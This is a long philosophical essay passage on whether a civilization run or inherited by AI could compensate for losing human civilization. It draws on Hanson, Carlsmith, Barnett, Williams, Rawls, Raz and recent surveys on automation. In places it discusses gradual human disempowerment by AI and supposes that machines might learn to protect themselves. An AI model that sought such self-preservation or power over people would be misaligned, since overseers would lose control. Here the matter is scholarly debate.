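In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs will be "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" for whatever parts of you shape your behaviour and that of your descendants, and says most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. We are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, which they will pass on to the AIs they build. Evolution favours creatures that promote their descendants, even very different ones,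 so he thinks it is a mistake to fight AIs for being strange.

He compares this fear to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those who stayed. Once both groups exist, each might reasonably take its own side. Before anyone has left, both future groups are our descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to prefer either.

A blog post, *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), criticizes Hanson for missing the basic distinction between cultural and biological inheritance. The two do differ. A music teacher passes on her way of holding the bow to hundreds of pupils, but few people would call them her descendants. Even if the word fits, we need not want whatever evolution favors. It also favors having as many children as possible, and most people who could have ten choose not to.

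The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, separates two claims in Hanson's writings. The first is that AIs will resemble us more than people fear, because companies will build them to fill human roles and the law will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer machines' values from the roles they fill, and that laws protecting people might fail if machines held most of the power. The second is that our human descendants will differ from us more than we expect. Hanson thinks values have changed over the centuries mostly through competition and accident, and little through reasoning, and will keep changing this way.

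Carlsmith finds this second claim more interesting but doubts that it should comfort anyone. Aristotle defended slavery. If hearing all the arguments would have convinced him that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning explains most such changes, so Aristotle might have stayed horrified however well he understood us. If our descendants' values would horrify us even after we understood them, that is a reason to worry about human descendants too. The descendants will be glad to have their values, but this doesn't help, because a population that loved causing suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented it.

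Carlsmith also has the impression that Hanson expects even unrestrained competition to produce a varied and interesting world. He alludes to Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips and asks, "is a diverse ecosystem of different office-supplies all that much of an improvement?" This is also an objection to premise 2, unless complexity counts only in practices that achieve something worthwhile. With that restriction, the office supplies are no longer a good successor, but a civilization of machine astronomers might be.

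### Barnett on the decline of the aristocracy

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, defends a slower transition. In a January 2025 comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues about how people might gradually lose influence, he argued that hardly anyone now regrets the aristocracy's loss of power during the industrial revolution. One reason he gives is that economies grew, so individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off as their class declined. The other is that most other people benefited.

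Barnett thinks the same could be true of people and AIs. People could trade with machines that had different goals, and both sides could gain. Machines might also have interests that deserve consideration, and we could let them grow up and pursue their own aims peacefully, as we let our children. He sees a credible possibility of "a flourishing AI civilization", which might be worth working for even if people had relatively little power in it. He considers the distinction between sentient and non-sentient minds far more important than the one between humans and machines.

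Another reader asked what people could offer in trade once machines did everything better. Barnett answered that they could own land, businesses and investments, and live on the proceeds as retired people do. He said the law would protect them, just as it protects each of us from the rest of humanity, which could easily overpower us. The reader objected that chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system to keep people out of their forests, and that if machines earned a better return on capital than people did, they would eventually own nearly all of it. When Wiblin suggested that people would be safe as long as they owned the machines, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, also brought up the aristocracy, noting that English aristocrats had owned the land.

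In an earlier comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett fairly objected that the word "disempowerment" can describe a future in which people receive under 1 per cent of the world's income but live very comfortably, as well as futures in which they come to real harm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* even argues that it might be a grave mistake *not* to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent.

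The aristocracy shows that a group can lose power without disaster for its members. It is weaker evidence about premise 3, because the people who gained power were also human. A duke's granddaughter and a weaver's grandson could go to the same university, marry and teach their children the same songs, so their civilization continued as the class declined. Whether human civilization would continue under machines, or would need to, depends on why "human" is in the premise. There are four main answers.

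### Requiring consciousness

On one view, a civilization has final value only if conscious beings take part in it. A defender of premise 2 already needs a similar condition to explain why Bostrom's uninhabited society is worthless despite its complexity. This condition would reduce the machine civilization's score from 60 to 0 if the machines were not conscious.

The condition doesn't mention human beings, though, and conscious machines would meet it. In passages from *Mind Children* collected on organism.earth, Moravec predicted that machines would develop consciousness comparable to ours, starting from the internal models they use to anticipate events. If he was right, a defender of this answer has no objection to the successor.

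Uncertainty about whether the machines are conscious helps the defender a little. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected score of their civilization is 18, below our 20. At 40 per cent it is 24. So people who care only about the expected score should refuse the exchange when the chance is below one in three, but they would lose their reason for refusing if they learned that the machines were conscious.

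### Machines that maintain themselves

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to think that present AI is far from meeting the condition. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from the resources around it, or it dies. Natural selection has therefore equipped it to tell what helps it from what harms it. A bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarcer, and an animal spits out a bitter berry before any poison can kill it. Heylighen traces all values back to this distinction. Humans can also imagine different futures and choose their own goals, but those choices still draw on drives that evolved to keep them alive.

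A chatbot produces answers for people but does not produce itself. Heylighen says that if the electricity failed, it would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply. He concludes that AI has "acquired preferences", learned from human writing and from training, but no "inherent values". He also thinks it has no feelings, because nothing that happens in a conversation can be good or bad for it. If he is right, a civilization of chatbots might preserve all our practices without anyone in it caring about them.

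The distinction between acquired and inherent values is less sharp than it looks. People acquire a love of opera from their parents or friends, and it is still their own. Heylighen would say that such a love rests on bodily drives, which a chatbot lacks. But he accepts that language models absorb human values from what people write, and people write a great deal about wanting to live. A machine might therefore learn to protect itself without having evolved to do so.

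The argument also depends on machines not having to sustain themselves, which could change. Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* that machines would one day handle their own maintenance and reproduction, so that culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. His Exes have to find their own energy and materials or die. By Heylighen's reasoning, they would have inherent values, and his main reason for denying that machines have feelings would not apply to them.

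A society in which machines provide everything would need machines at least partly like these, because they would also have to make the chips, power stations and spare parts, with no human staff to restore the electricity. The system as a whole would then build itself, although a single chatbot still would not. Heylighen could reply that the system does so only because people want its goods, so its goals still come from outside. That is plausible in version 4, where people could tell the factories to stop, but less so in version 1, where nobody is left to serve. The argument from self-maintenance is therefore strongest for today's chatbots and weakest for the machines in premise 3.

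Heylighen finds it reassuring that AI lacks inherent values, because he thinks selfishness and the desire to dominate come from competing for resources. Machines that had survived such competition would be better candidates to succeed humanity, but also more dangerous to the people they succeeded.

### Keeping the civilization we have

Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things gives us a reason to refuse the exchange even if the machines are conscious. Being human matters here only because the existing civilization happens to be human. If machines had been on Earth first, they would have had the same reason not to let us replace them.

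Gradual replacement is the weak point in the conservative case for keeping civilization human. Suppose that whenever an English judge retires, a machine that has assisted her for ten years takes her place. It follows the same precedents and hears the same kinds of case. After forty years no human judges remain, though nobody has abolished the courts. If the courts are still the same institution, a conservative has kept what he wanted, and the same could happen in the schools, the theatres and parliament. If they are not the same, something about human judges must have mattered, and we still need to explain what it was.

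Conservatism also gives no objection to a machine civilization on another planet that leaves ours alone.

### Loyalty to human beings

The English philosopher Bernard Williams offered a reason that applies to humans as such. According to the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he described his lecture of that name as a reply to philosophers who think giving human beings special treatment is a prejudice like racism or sexism. He thought these critics were projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

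*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains Williams's argument for giving humans special treatment. Williams believed that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. We can rescue a person before a dog without thinking that people are more important in some absolute sense. It is enough that "human beings matter more to us". Critics such as Peter Singer would rather base special treatment on properties like rationality or self-awareness. Williams asks why those properties should count. If the critics answer that people care about them, people also care about being human. If they answer that the world is simply better for containing them, they are assuming that the universe has a point of view after all.

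Sutton asks us to judge succession from the point of view of the universe. Williams would answer that no such point of view exists and that Sutton is expressing his own enthusiasm for design.

Williams also imagined visitors from space, wiser and better than us, who conclude that removing our prejudices, or removing us, would improve the universe. He doubted that his opponents could justify resisting. Someone who thinks that only intelligence and moral goodness count might have to help the visitors. Those who resist can appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams compared to the loyalty of a cultural or ethnic group that refuses to let another dominate or absorb it. He knew that such loyalties have caused much violence and lying.

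The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that racists could treat race as a basic reason in the same way, and that critics can appeal to properties that people value without believing in any cosmic order. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked, and that critics who appeal to what people value are on no firmer ground than Williams himself. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, also holds that readers have misunderstood the essay. Still, these replies don't settle which group loyalties are acceptable and why this one would need no justification, a question raised in a set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. The notes add that valuing certain properties need not be a disguised preference for humans, because we can apply the same standard to animals and think more highly of those that have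 culture. Anyone who applied the standard this way would have to apply it to machines too.

Machines make the question harder to avoid because, unlike animals, they could ask for reasons. Williams observed that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves but animals never will, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. A machine could also appeal to loyalty to its own kind, and a defender who relied on Williams could not say that it was wrong to do so.

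Loyalty also fits awkwardly into the argument. Premise 1 is that a civilization can be good, but Williams rejects the idea that anything is important in the absolute sense. A defender who uses his argument should probably claim only that *we* have reason to value human civilization for its own sake. The loyalty Williams defends is to human beings, and the idle people of version 2 are as human as we are. This loyalty is therefore a reason to keep them alive but not, by itself, to want them to run their own courts.

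### Inheriting a culture

The remaining answer is that another civilization makes up for the loss of ours only if it inherits ours. If part of our civilization's value comes from its history, as with Lincoln's pen, machines that invented law and music from nothing would not continue anything. Frick's imaginary generations, who know nothing of those who came before, would not either, even though they are human.

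But machines that learned from us might pass this test. Language models learn by predicting the next words in billions of texts that people wrote, and Hanson expects machines to take friendship, law and inquiry from us. Requiring biological descent as well would exclude them, but that seems arbitrary, since an adopted child can inherit a family's recipes, religion and jokes as fully as a biological child can.

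MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) reports the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that our relationship to thinking, feeling robots would be more like that between parents and children than that between strangers. His argument is about what we would owe such robots. We could owe them a great deal, as parents owe their children, without having to give up our own place in civilization to them.

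A more promising requirement is that the successors learn by working with the people they succeed, questioning them and answering to them. An apprentice violin maker works beside her teacher, asks why he does things a certain way and sometimes changes his mind. A conqueror who carries off a library has all the texts but has never had to answer to the people who wrote them. Machines that learned mainly from stored text are closer to the conqueror. But a machine could serve an apprenticeship, as the judge's assistant did, so this requirement sets conditions for succession without ruling it out. Sutton says it is up to us whether to call the machines our offspring, but whether they have learned to make violins is a matter of fact.

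### Humans and machines in one civilization

People and machines might also share a civilization. In *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends decentralized cooperation over central control, and BetaKit explains that he means people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. Suppose the town orchestra of forty people takes in forty machines. They rehearse together, some of the machines compose, and people and machines both teach the town's children. The courts and schools also take in machines to work alongside people.

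In an orchestra of forty people and forty machines, all eighty players count if consciousness is what matters and the machines have it. If the machines feel nothing, the forty people are playing with elaborate instruments, and their music can still be valuable, as organ music is. A civilization shared with machines likewise keeps much of its value either way, as long as people keep taking part. But conscious machines would have claims of their own, and anyone who gives them full credit for their part in a civilization should also consider how it treats them. Moravec thought people should have few qualms about keeping even superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

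If forty machines joined an orchestra of forty people, a conservative would be content as long as all the people kept their places. A century later, the orchestra of eighty would be the valuable thing that already existed, and the conservative would have a reason to keep the machines.

Loyalty to one's species allows the town to prefer a human violinist for a vacant orchestra seat. But the cultural groups Williams uses as his model often accept newcomers, and people who had played beside a machine for thirty years might come to think of it as one of them. One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that machines would unite against people, since clever people have never united against everyone else. If that reader is right, the town's rivalries might be between two orchestras that each have human and machine players.

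The shared orchestra is the easiest case for someone who cares about inheritance to accept, because everyone in it learns the same music from the same teachers. But a town with such an orchestra could stop being recognizably human without anyone noticing when. If it began with ten thousand people and ten thousand machines, and the machines doubled in number every ten years while the people did not increase, after a century there would be 10.24 million machines and people would make up about 0.1 per cent of the population. Barnett might compare them to aristocrats living comfortably in a society they no longer run. Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that they could stay comfortable for long. If people did stay comfortable, and the machines were conscious, had learned from people and had left the older choirs and courts in place, a defender of premise 3 would have no reason to object except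 loyalty to human beings.

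## Weighing civilization against prosperity and individual choice

Suppose human civilization loses something when machines provide everything, and no machine civilization makes up for it. Premise 5 is that this loss outweighs the gain in prosperity. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still reject this premise, just as a villager can be sorry that her local hospital has closed and still prefer to have her operation at the better one in town.

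Imagine that a human-run society scores 7 for its members' welfare and 8 for its civilization, and a machine-provided one scores 9 and 2. To compare them we need a weight, w, for how many points of welfare one point of civilization is worth. Then

total = welfare + w × civilization.

The human-run society scores 7 + 8w and the machine-provided one 9 + 2w. The human-run society is better only if 6w is greater than 2, so w must exceed 1/3. With w at 1/4, it scores 9 and the machine-provided society scores 9.5. With w at 1/2, the scores are 11 and 10.

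Nobody knows how to measure w, and Fanciullo's complaint that additional value views choose their weights arbitrarily applies here too. But the example shows that a defender of premise 5 has to claim people should give up a point of welfare for three points of civilization. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on who gives up the welfare.

### What three rules ask of the poor

An average of 7 can hide a lot of hardship. Suppose nine million of the ten million people in the human-run society are at 7.5, and the other million, who can't afford a doctor or a dry house, are at 2.5. Machines would bring everyone up to 9.

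| Rule | Which society it favours | What it asks of the poorest million |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with w at 1/2 | Human-run | To stay at 2.5 when they could have 9 |
| Threshold: nobody below 5 for the sake of civilization | Machine-provided, until the human-run society lifts everyone to 5 | Nothing below 5, but perhaps the gain from 5 to 9 |
| Absolute priority for civilization | Human-run | Any sacrifice at all |

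The weighted sum does not account for how welfare is distributed. Keeping the human-run society lowers welfare by 1.5 points for each of the nine million and by 6.5 points for each of the poor, so the poor, who are a tenth of the population, bear almost a third of the total loss.

The threshold rule puts the poor first. The nine million could lift them to 5 by giving up about 0.28 points each, if welfare could be transferred without loss. After that, the weighted sum could determine the choice. The American philosopher John Rawls gave this rule some support in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he denied that a just and good society must wait for a high material standard of living. He thought people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that great wealth can become a distraction. But someone has to choose the threshold, and 5 is no easier to justify than a value for w.

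If civilization has absolute priority, the smallest gain in it outweighs any loss of welfare. Rawls gives the example of someone arguing that the philosophy and art of the ancient Greeks justified their slavery, if slavery was necessary to achieve them. Hardly anyone would accept that today. The opposite rule gives welfare absolute priority and uses civilization only to break ties. Under that rule, premise 5 is false whenever machines leave people even slightly better off.

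The most defensible version of premise 5 therefore has a floor for welfare and a moderate weight above it. Its defender also has to compare more than two societies. In a third, machines might farm and treat the sick while people keep the courts, schools and theatres. This society scores 8.5 and 6, so it beats the machine-provided one if w is above 1/8, and the human-run one unless w is above 3/4. For most moderate weights, then, a defender of premise 5 should favour something like version 4, where people are active and in charge, with machines doing the farming.

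### Making individuals pay

Robert Nozick would object to adding up the scores at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he observes that a person may sensibly accept some pain at the dentist to avoid more later. The patient who suffers is also the one who benefits. He argues that a society cannot justify burdening some members for its overall good in the same way, because it is not a being with a good of its own. On his view, a state that makes a baker pay for an opera house simply uses the baker for the benefit of other people.

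Nozick's objection concerns what we may do to people, while the welfarist objection is that only individual well-being has final value. On Nozick's view, even if a civilization had enormous final value, it would not follow that anyone may make the baker pay for it. But a welfarist could tax the baker if opera made enough people happy.

Nozick's argument counts against more taxes than most critics of premise 5 want to reject. He also rejected taxing the rich to feed the poor, and he considered taxes on earnings on a par with forced labour. Someone who accepts taxes for hospitals needs a different reason to reject taxes for choirs. The comparison with forced labour is also much weaker when machines do all the work, because a tax on their output takes nobody's working hours. Nozick could still object that it takes the owners' property.

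He did leave room for people to protect a civilization voluntarily. The last part of his book describes a framework in which people can form whatever communities they like and give them strict internal rules if the members consent. A valley could agree to have only human surgeons, for example. But such communities would have to keep attracting members, including the children who grow up in them.

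Rawls had a different objection. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, wealth or ideals. They would not agree to let the state promote one ideal of human excellence, since they might not share it. He concluded that the intrinsic value of opera or universities does not alone justify state subsidies at significant expense to people who get no compensating benefit.

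Rawls did allow two exceptions, however. *A Theory of Justice* lets citizens fund such things if almost all of them agree on how to share the cost. *Justice as Fairness* (2001) adds that once a society has achieved fundamental justice, its voters may devote large resources to grand projects in art and science. Rawls also thought that people depend on one another to flourish. He compared a good society to an orchestra whose members could each have learned any instrument but have each perfected one, so that all of them share in abilities they never had time to develop. He said that citizens of a just society would prize their common institutions as good in themselves. He objected to making unwilling people pay for someone else's ideal, which leaves them free to value a civilization.

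### Choosing a culture together

The philosopher Joseph Raz rejected the idea that the state should stay out of questions about the good life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. The man has enough food and can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, but he isn't autonomous, because autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options.

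People cannot create most of those options alone. Nobody can be a barrister without courts, or sing in a choir without other singers. On Raz's view, a state that keeps such practices going gives its citizens more ways of life to choose from. It can do this without forcing anyone to join, by awarding honours, giving grants or taxing some kinds of leisure more than others. Version 2 of the machine-provided society, where people are idle, resembles a very comfortable version of Raz's pit, because its residents can choose between thousands of films but can't argue a case in court.

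Raz's argument is stronger as a reply to Rawls than as support for the argument against machine provision. Raz held that everything good is good because it contributes to human life. He would therefore protect the courts and choirs for the sake of people who might want to join them, which a welfarist can accept. He also asked only for an adequate range of options, so if a society still had forty musical traditions, his argument would give little reason to rescue another.

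The philosopher Charles Taylor comes closer to premise 1. In his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990), he argued that some goods don't break down into benefits for separate people. Frank and equal relations between neighbours, for example, exist only in a shared understanding of how people should treat one another. A dam's protection does break down this way, because each household behind it could in principle have built its own wall. If Taylor is right, people who vote to protect their culture are choosing a good they can have only in common, and no separate social being has to exist to benefit from it.

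Quebec made such a choice in 1977 with a law that requires most children, including the children of immigrants, to attend school in French. Taylor defended the aim of ensuring that future generations will still include French speakers. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied that we can't preserve cultures as we preserve species, because a culture survives only if its members find it convincing. He argued that guaranteeing its survival would take away their freedom to reject it.

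Habermas's point limits what a majority may do for the sake of human civilization. A majority could fund schools where people teach one another, giving children something they might otherwise never have known, but it could not make those children continue as adults. A choice can also be unfree even when nobody forbids the alternative. If one generation lets every theatre close, the next can't simply decide to join a theatre company.

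### When people keep a practice on purpose

Some policies for protecting a civilization might spoil what they protect. *Building a Postwork Utopia*, by the philosopher John Danaher (2017), cites a list by Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog of four goods that work can provide besides money: mastery, community, social contribution and status. Only some of these goods depend on the work being necessary. A baker who knows that a machine bakes better bread can still master baking and enjoy the company of other bakers, but she contributes much less if her customers would eat equally well without her.

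Danaher proposes that people play games instead of looking for ways to contribute. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, for whom a game has a goal that can be understood apart from the game, rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching it, and players who accept those rules for the sake of playing. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but may not carry it there. According to Danaher, Thomas Hurka finds two kinds of value in games. One is the achievement of overcoming complicated obstacles, which resembles the deeper knowledge that comes from explaining many facts by one law rather than listing them. The other is the value of the playing itself, since it hardly matters whether the ball is in the hole.

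Hurka nevertheless thinks that a life of games is a lesser one, because players are cut off from goods such as truth and helping others. Danaher answers that those goods make sense only in an imperfect world, where people suffer and don't know things. This answer overlooks the real ends that people would still have besides games. Even if a machine had worked out all of physics, a child still wouldn't understand it, and a widow would still want her friends to come to the funeral.

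**Keeping work that machines do better.** In 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol, and attendants kept pumping it for decades. The law gave people jobs, but few would call pumping petrol an important part of civilization. Surgery does involve great skill, but making patients accept a human surgeon who is worse than a machine uses them so that someone else can practise that skill. Keeping human work makes more sense where customers want a person to do it, though a law may hardly be needed there.

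The mere existence of a better machine can also change what the work means. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer can profit by publicly demonstrating a machine before licensing it, because the demonstration makes human work less valuable. Workers may find their jobs less meaningful before they lose them. If so, a law that keeps the baker employed can't fully protect what she used to get from baking.

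A law that only human beings may be judges, jurors or members of parliament has a better chance of preserving what matters. A defendant can want a verdict from people who live under the same laws and could one day stand where he stands, and a more accurate machine would not meet that wish. But the office loses its point if the judge merely signs what the machine recommends. The harm may also fall on a few people. Suppose human judges convict 2 per cent of innocent defendants and machines would convict 1 per cent. Keeping human judges would then convict an extra 100 of every 10,000 innocent defendants. It would be easier to justify having human judges decide the sentence and hear the appeal while machines check the evidence for errors.

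**Subsidizing arts and skills.** Carpenters in Japan have rebuilt the shrine at Ise roughly every twenty years since the seventh century, with some interruptions. Each building could last longer, but rebuilding it lets experienced carpenters train younger ones. People accept the craft as authentic even though it is kept up deliberately, partly because worshippers use the shrine. A subsidy for a play that no one wants to see or perform would preserve much less. Ronald Dworkin, a liberal legal philosopher, argued in 1985 that the state may support the arts to pass on a rich stock of forms and possibilities, without deciding which arts are best. By that argument, a state might pay for drama schools and let audiences choose the plays.

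**Slowing automation** is the only one of the four policies that keeps the work necessary. Until someone builds a surgical machine, patients need the surgeon. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best to adopt a transformative technology gradually, because its harms are uncertain and the people adopting it don't bear all of them. A slower pace would also let people find out which practices they miss before the last practitioners retire. But if a machine would save a thousand patients a year, waiting five years means five thousand more deaths, and under the threshold rule those patients could reasonably refuse to die to preserve the surgeons' craft. The case for going slowly is much stronger for automated parliaments than for automated medicine.

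### Ranking societies by their civilization

Scoring one society 8 for civilization and another 2 carries a risk, because people have used such rankings to justify despotism. Mill's *On Liberty* argues that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for his own good. A paragraph later, Mill excludes "backward states of society", where he thinks the people are still like children. He writes that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it.

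Mill had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, so the exclusion had practical significance. The political theorist Uday Singh Mehta argued in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999) that the problem goes deeper than the prejudice of Mill's time, because liberals who measured every people against one standard of progress could easily see unfamiliar ways of life as earlier stages of their own. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill does say of the Mormons that he knows of no community with "a right to force another to be civilized". But the Mormons had left a society that he already considered civilized, so the remark doesn't clearly protect the people he had excluded.

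A defender of the argument can separate how good a society is from who may rule it. Someone may think that her neighbour wastes his evenings without having any right to run his life. Empires have also destroyed languages, courts and crafts, so valuing civilizations for their own sake gives a reason to condemn conquest. This reply is good but incomplete. Mill allowed despotism only for the benefit of the people it governed, but he left the despot to decide whether they were benefiting. Separating value from authority therefore helps only if the people who judge societies never have the power to act on their judgments.

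Judging societies by their shared practices, rather than by their officials and records, is fairer to peoples like the Aka. But a weighted sum could still rank a contented band of foragers below an unhappy kingdom with good architecture. A defender could avoid this by using the scores only to compare possible futures for their own society, and leaving other peoples to compare their own.

The same danger could arise in future. Suppose in three hundred years one country has kept its human courts and farms, while the people next door live happily in version 2. The first country might decide that those people are like children who need to be taught to govern themselves, and send an army to switch off their machines. If Mill was wrong about India, the first country would be wrong too. It could reasonably offer them teachers, and a home to anyone who wanted to leave.

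### An explanation in terms of capabilities

A rival view explains most of these worries without giving a civilization any value of its own. The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. A man who fasts and a man who starves both go without food, but only the man who fasts could choose to eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed central capabilities, including practical reason, play and control over one's political and material surroundings. She argued that every society should bring each person up to a minimum level of all of them.

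People in version 2 lack several of these capabilities. Once nobody practises law, a resident who wants to become a barrister can't. People in version 3, where machines direct society, can study and play, but they have no control over their political surroundings. Version 4 can pass every test. The capability view therefore gives grounds for objecting to the versions that most people find troubling. Since it counts the loss in particular people's lives, it doesn't imply that a poor family must wait for medicine because a civilization needs its hospitals.

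Ruan has applied this approach to an economy in which machines can do most intellectual work. Flourishing Value Theory defines the value of a system or policy as the difference it makes to the lasting capabilities of "persons and communities" to flourish. It also takes account of how those capabilities are shared and of the planet's limits. Ruan thinks price and output become worse guides to value as machine-made goods become abundant. For example, a medical insight that costs almost nothing to copy may have a price near zero but save many lives.

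The theory also has a version of the threshold rule. An institution may openly trade one good for another as long as neither falls below a certain floor, because gains elsewhere can't make up for a loss below it. The floors protect basic health and material security, agency, the environment, and minorities who might otherwise suffer for everyone else's benefit. Agency includes the ability to refuse, to appeal to a human being and to revise one's own aims. The human-run society that leaves a million people at 2.5 would probably fall below the floor for material security. Version 3 would fall below the floor for agency, since its people can't change what the machines decide. Under Ruan's rule, we would therefore look for a third society, as we did after considering the earlier figures.

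Ruan compares two firms that use identical AI systems to halve the hours of work they need. One lays people off quickly and passes the gains to its shareholders. The other shortens the working week, shares its profits, lets staff contest automated decisions and moves them into mentoring and care. Both firms have the same output, but the second leaves people with more security, time and skill. On this view, automation is good for people only if something else takes over what work did for them. Ruan deliberately leaves out equations and wants democratic institutions to set the weights and minimums, so for now the framework can't be used to work out how much output a community should give up to keep its carpenters.

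The difference between this view and premise 1 shows in a society where everyone could learn the violin, argue a case or stand for parliament, with good teachers available, but nobody ever does. Under a theory that counts only capabilities, nothing is wrong, because these people choose not to use theirs. Ruan might still object, since in Ruan's theory it also matters whether capabilities turn into good lives. But if the people were flourishing in some other way, only someone who valued the civilization itself would object. This situation might be hard to sustain, however. One person can't join a string quartet unless three others play, so a capability that nobody uses tends to disappear. People who care only about capabilities would therefore often want to protect the same practices as people who value the civilization.

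### What people say they want

Most surveys cover people's views on jobs, and few cover their views on whole societies. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies in which a total of 595 participants imagined the year 2050 after a particular change, such as action on climate change, the legalization of marijuana or the growing power of a religious group. They rated how society would differ from today in its problems, such as crime, its development, such as technology, and its people's character and values. Only their expectations about how warm and moral people would be were consistently linked to whether they supported the change now. The studies didn't cover automation, but the result fits Mill's concern with what sort of people a society produces better than it fits a concern with output or institutions.

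Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults which occupations they would let AI take over. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was in 2025 and then for AI that outperformed people at lower cost. The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. Support stayed low for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) reports that people had moral objections to even flawless AI in about 12 per cent of occupations. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings, which works out at ten per person and about 25 per occupation, so the result for any single job is rough.

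People are much less willing to let AI decide things about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let unsupervised AI make the final decision on parole, hiring, loans, college places or who gets a medical procedure first. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, wanted AI kept out altogether. The sample was not random, although the researchers weighted it to match the population. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), based on 2,500 adults in March, found a similar pattern, in which people were comfortable with AI proofreading but not with it making diagnoses or driving their taxis. Some of this is probably distrust of present machines, which might fade as they improve. Unlike Friis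 and Riley's second question, the Rutgers question was not designed to remove that distrust.

Other surveys ask what people would hand over in their own lives. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Yijia Shao and colleagues, American workers favoured automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks they do, even after considering the loss of jobs and enjoyment. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), by Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a particular task they would want it to do if it could handle the task alone, with five possible answers from none to all. People wanted more automation for travel and communication than for health or professional work. Those who worried that handing over a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less automation. The survey also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should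 do the task. Wheeler and colleagues emphasize that people want to stay involved, but only 8.8 per cent of the written answers they could classify explicitly asked to keep the final say or some other form of control, while 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Workers said what percentage of their salary, from 60 to 120, they would need as a guaranteed income to leave their job voluntarily. Most would leave for their full salary, but one in five would stay even for 120 per cent. A third of those whom Jacobs could classify valued work mainly for purpose, learning or contributing to society, and 26 per cent mainly for pay and benefits. These shares are uncertain because about a third of the classifications involved ties, which Jacobs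 generally resolved in favour of motives other than pay, and because the Indian sample was unusually urban and educated.

Jacobs's question also concerns one person leaving. A nurse who takes the money can assume that other nurses will look after her when she is ill. Friis and Riley's participants likewise judged occupations one at a time, so someone could accept a machine in place of each of the baker, the bank clerk and the postman without considering a town where machines had replaced all three.
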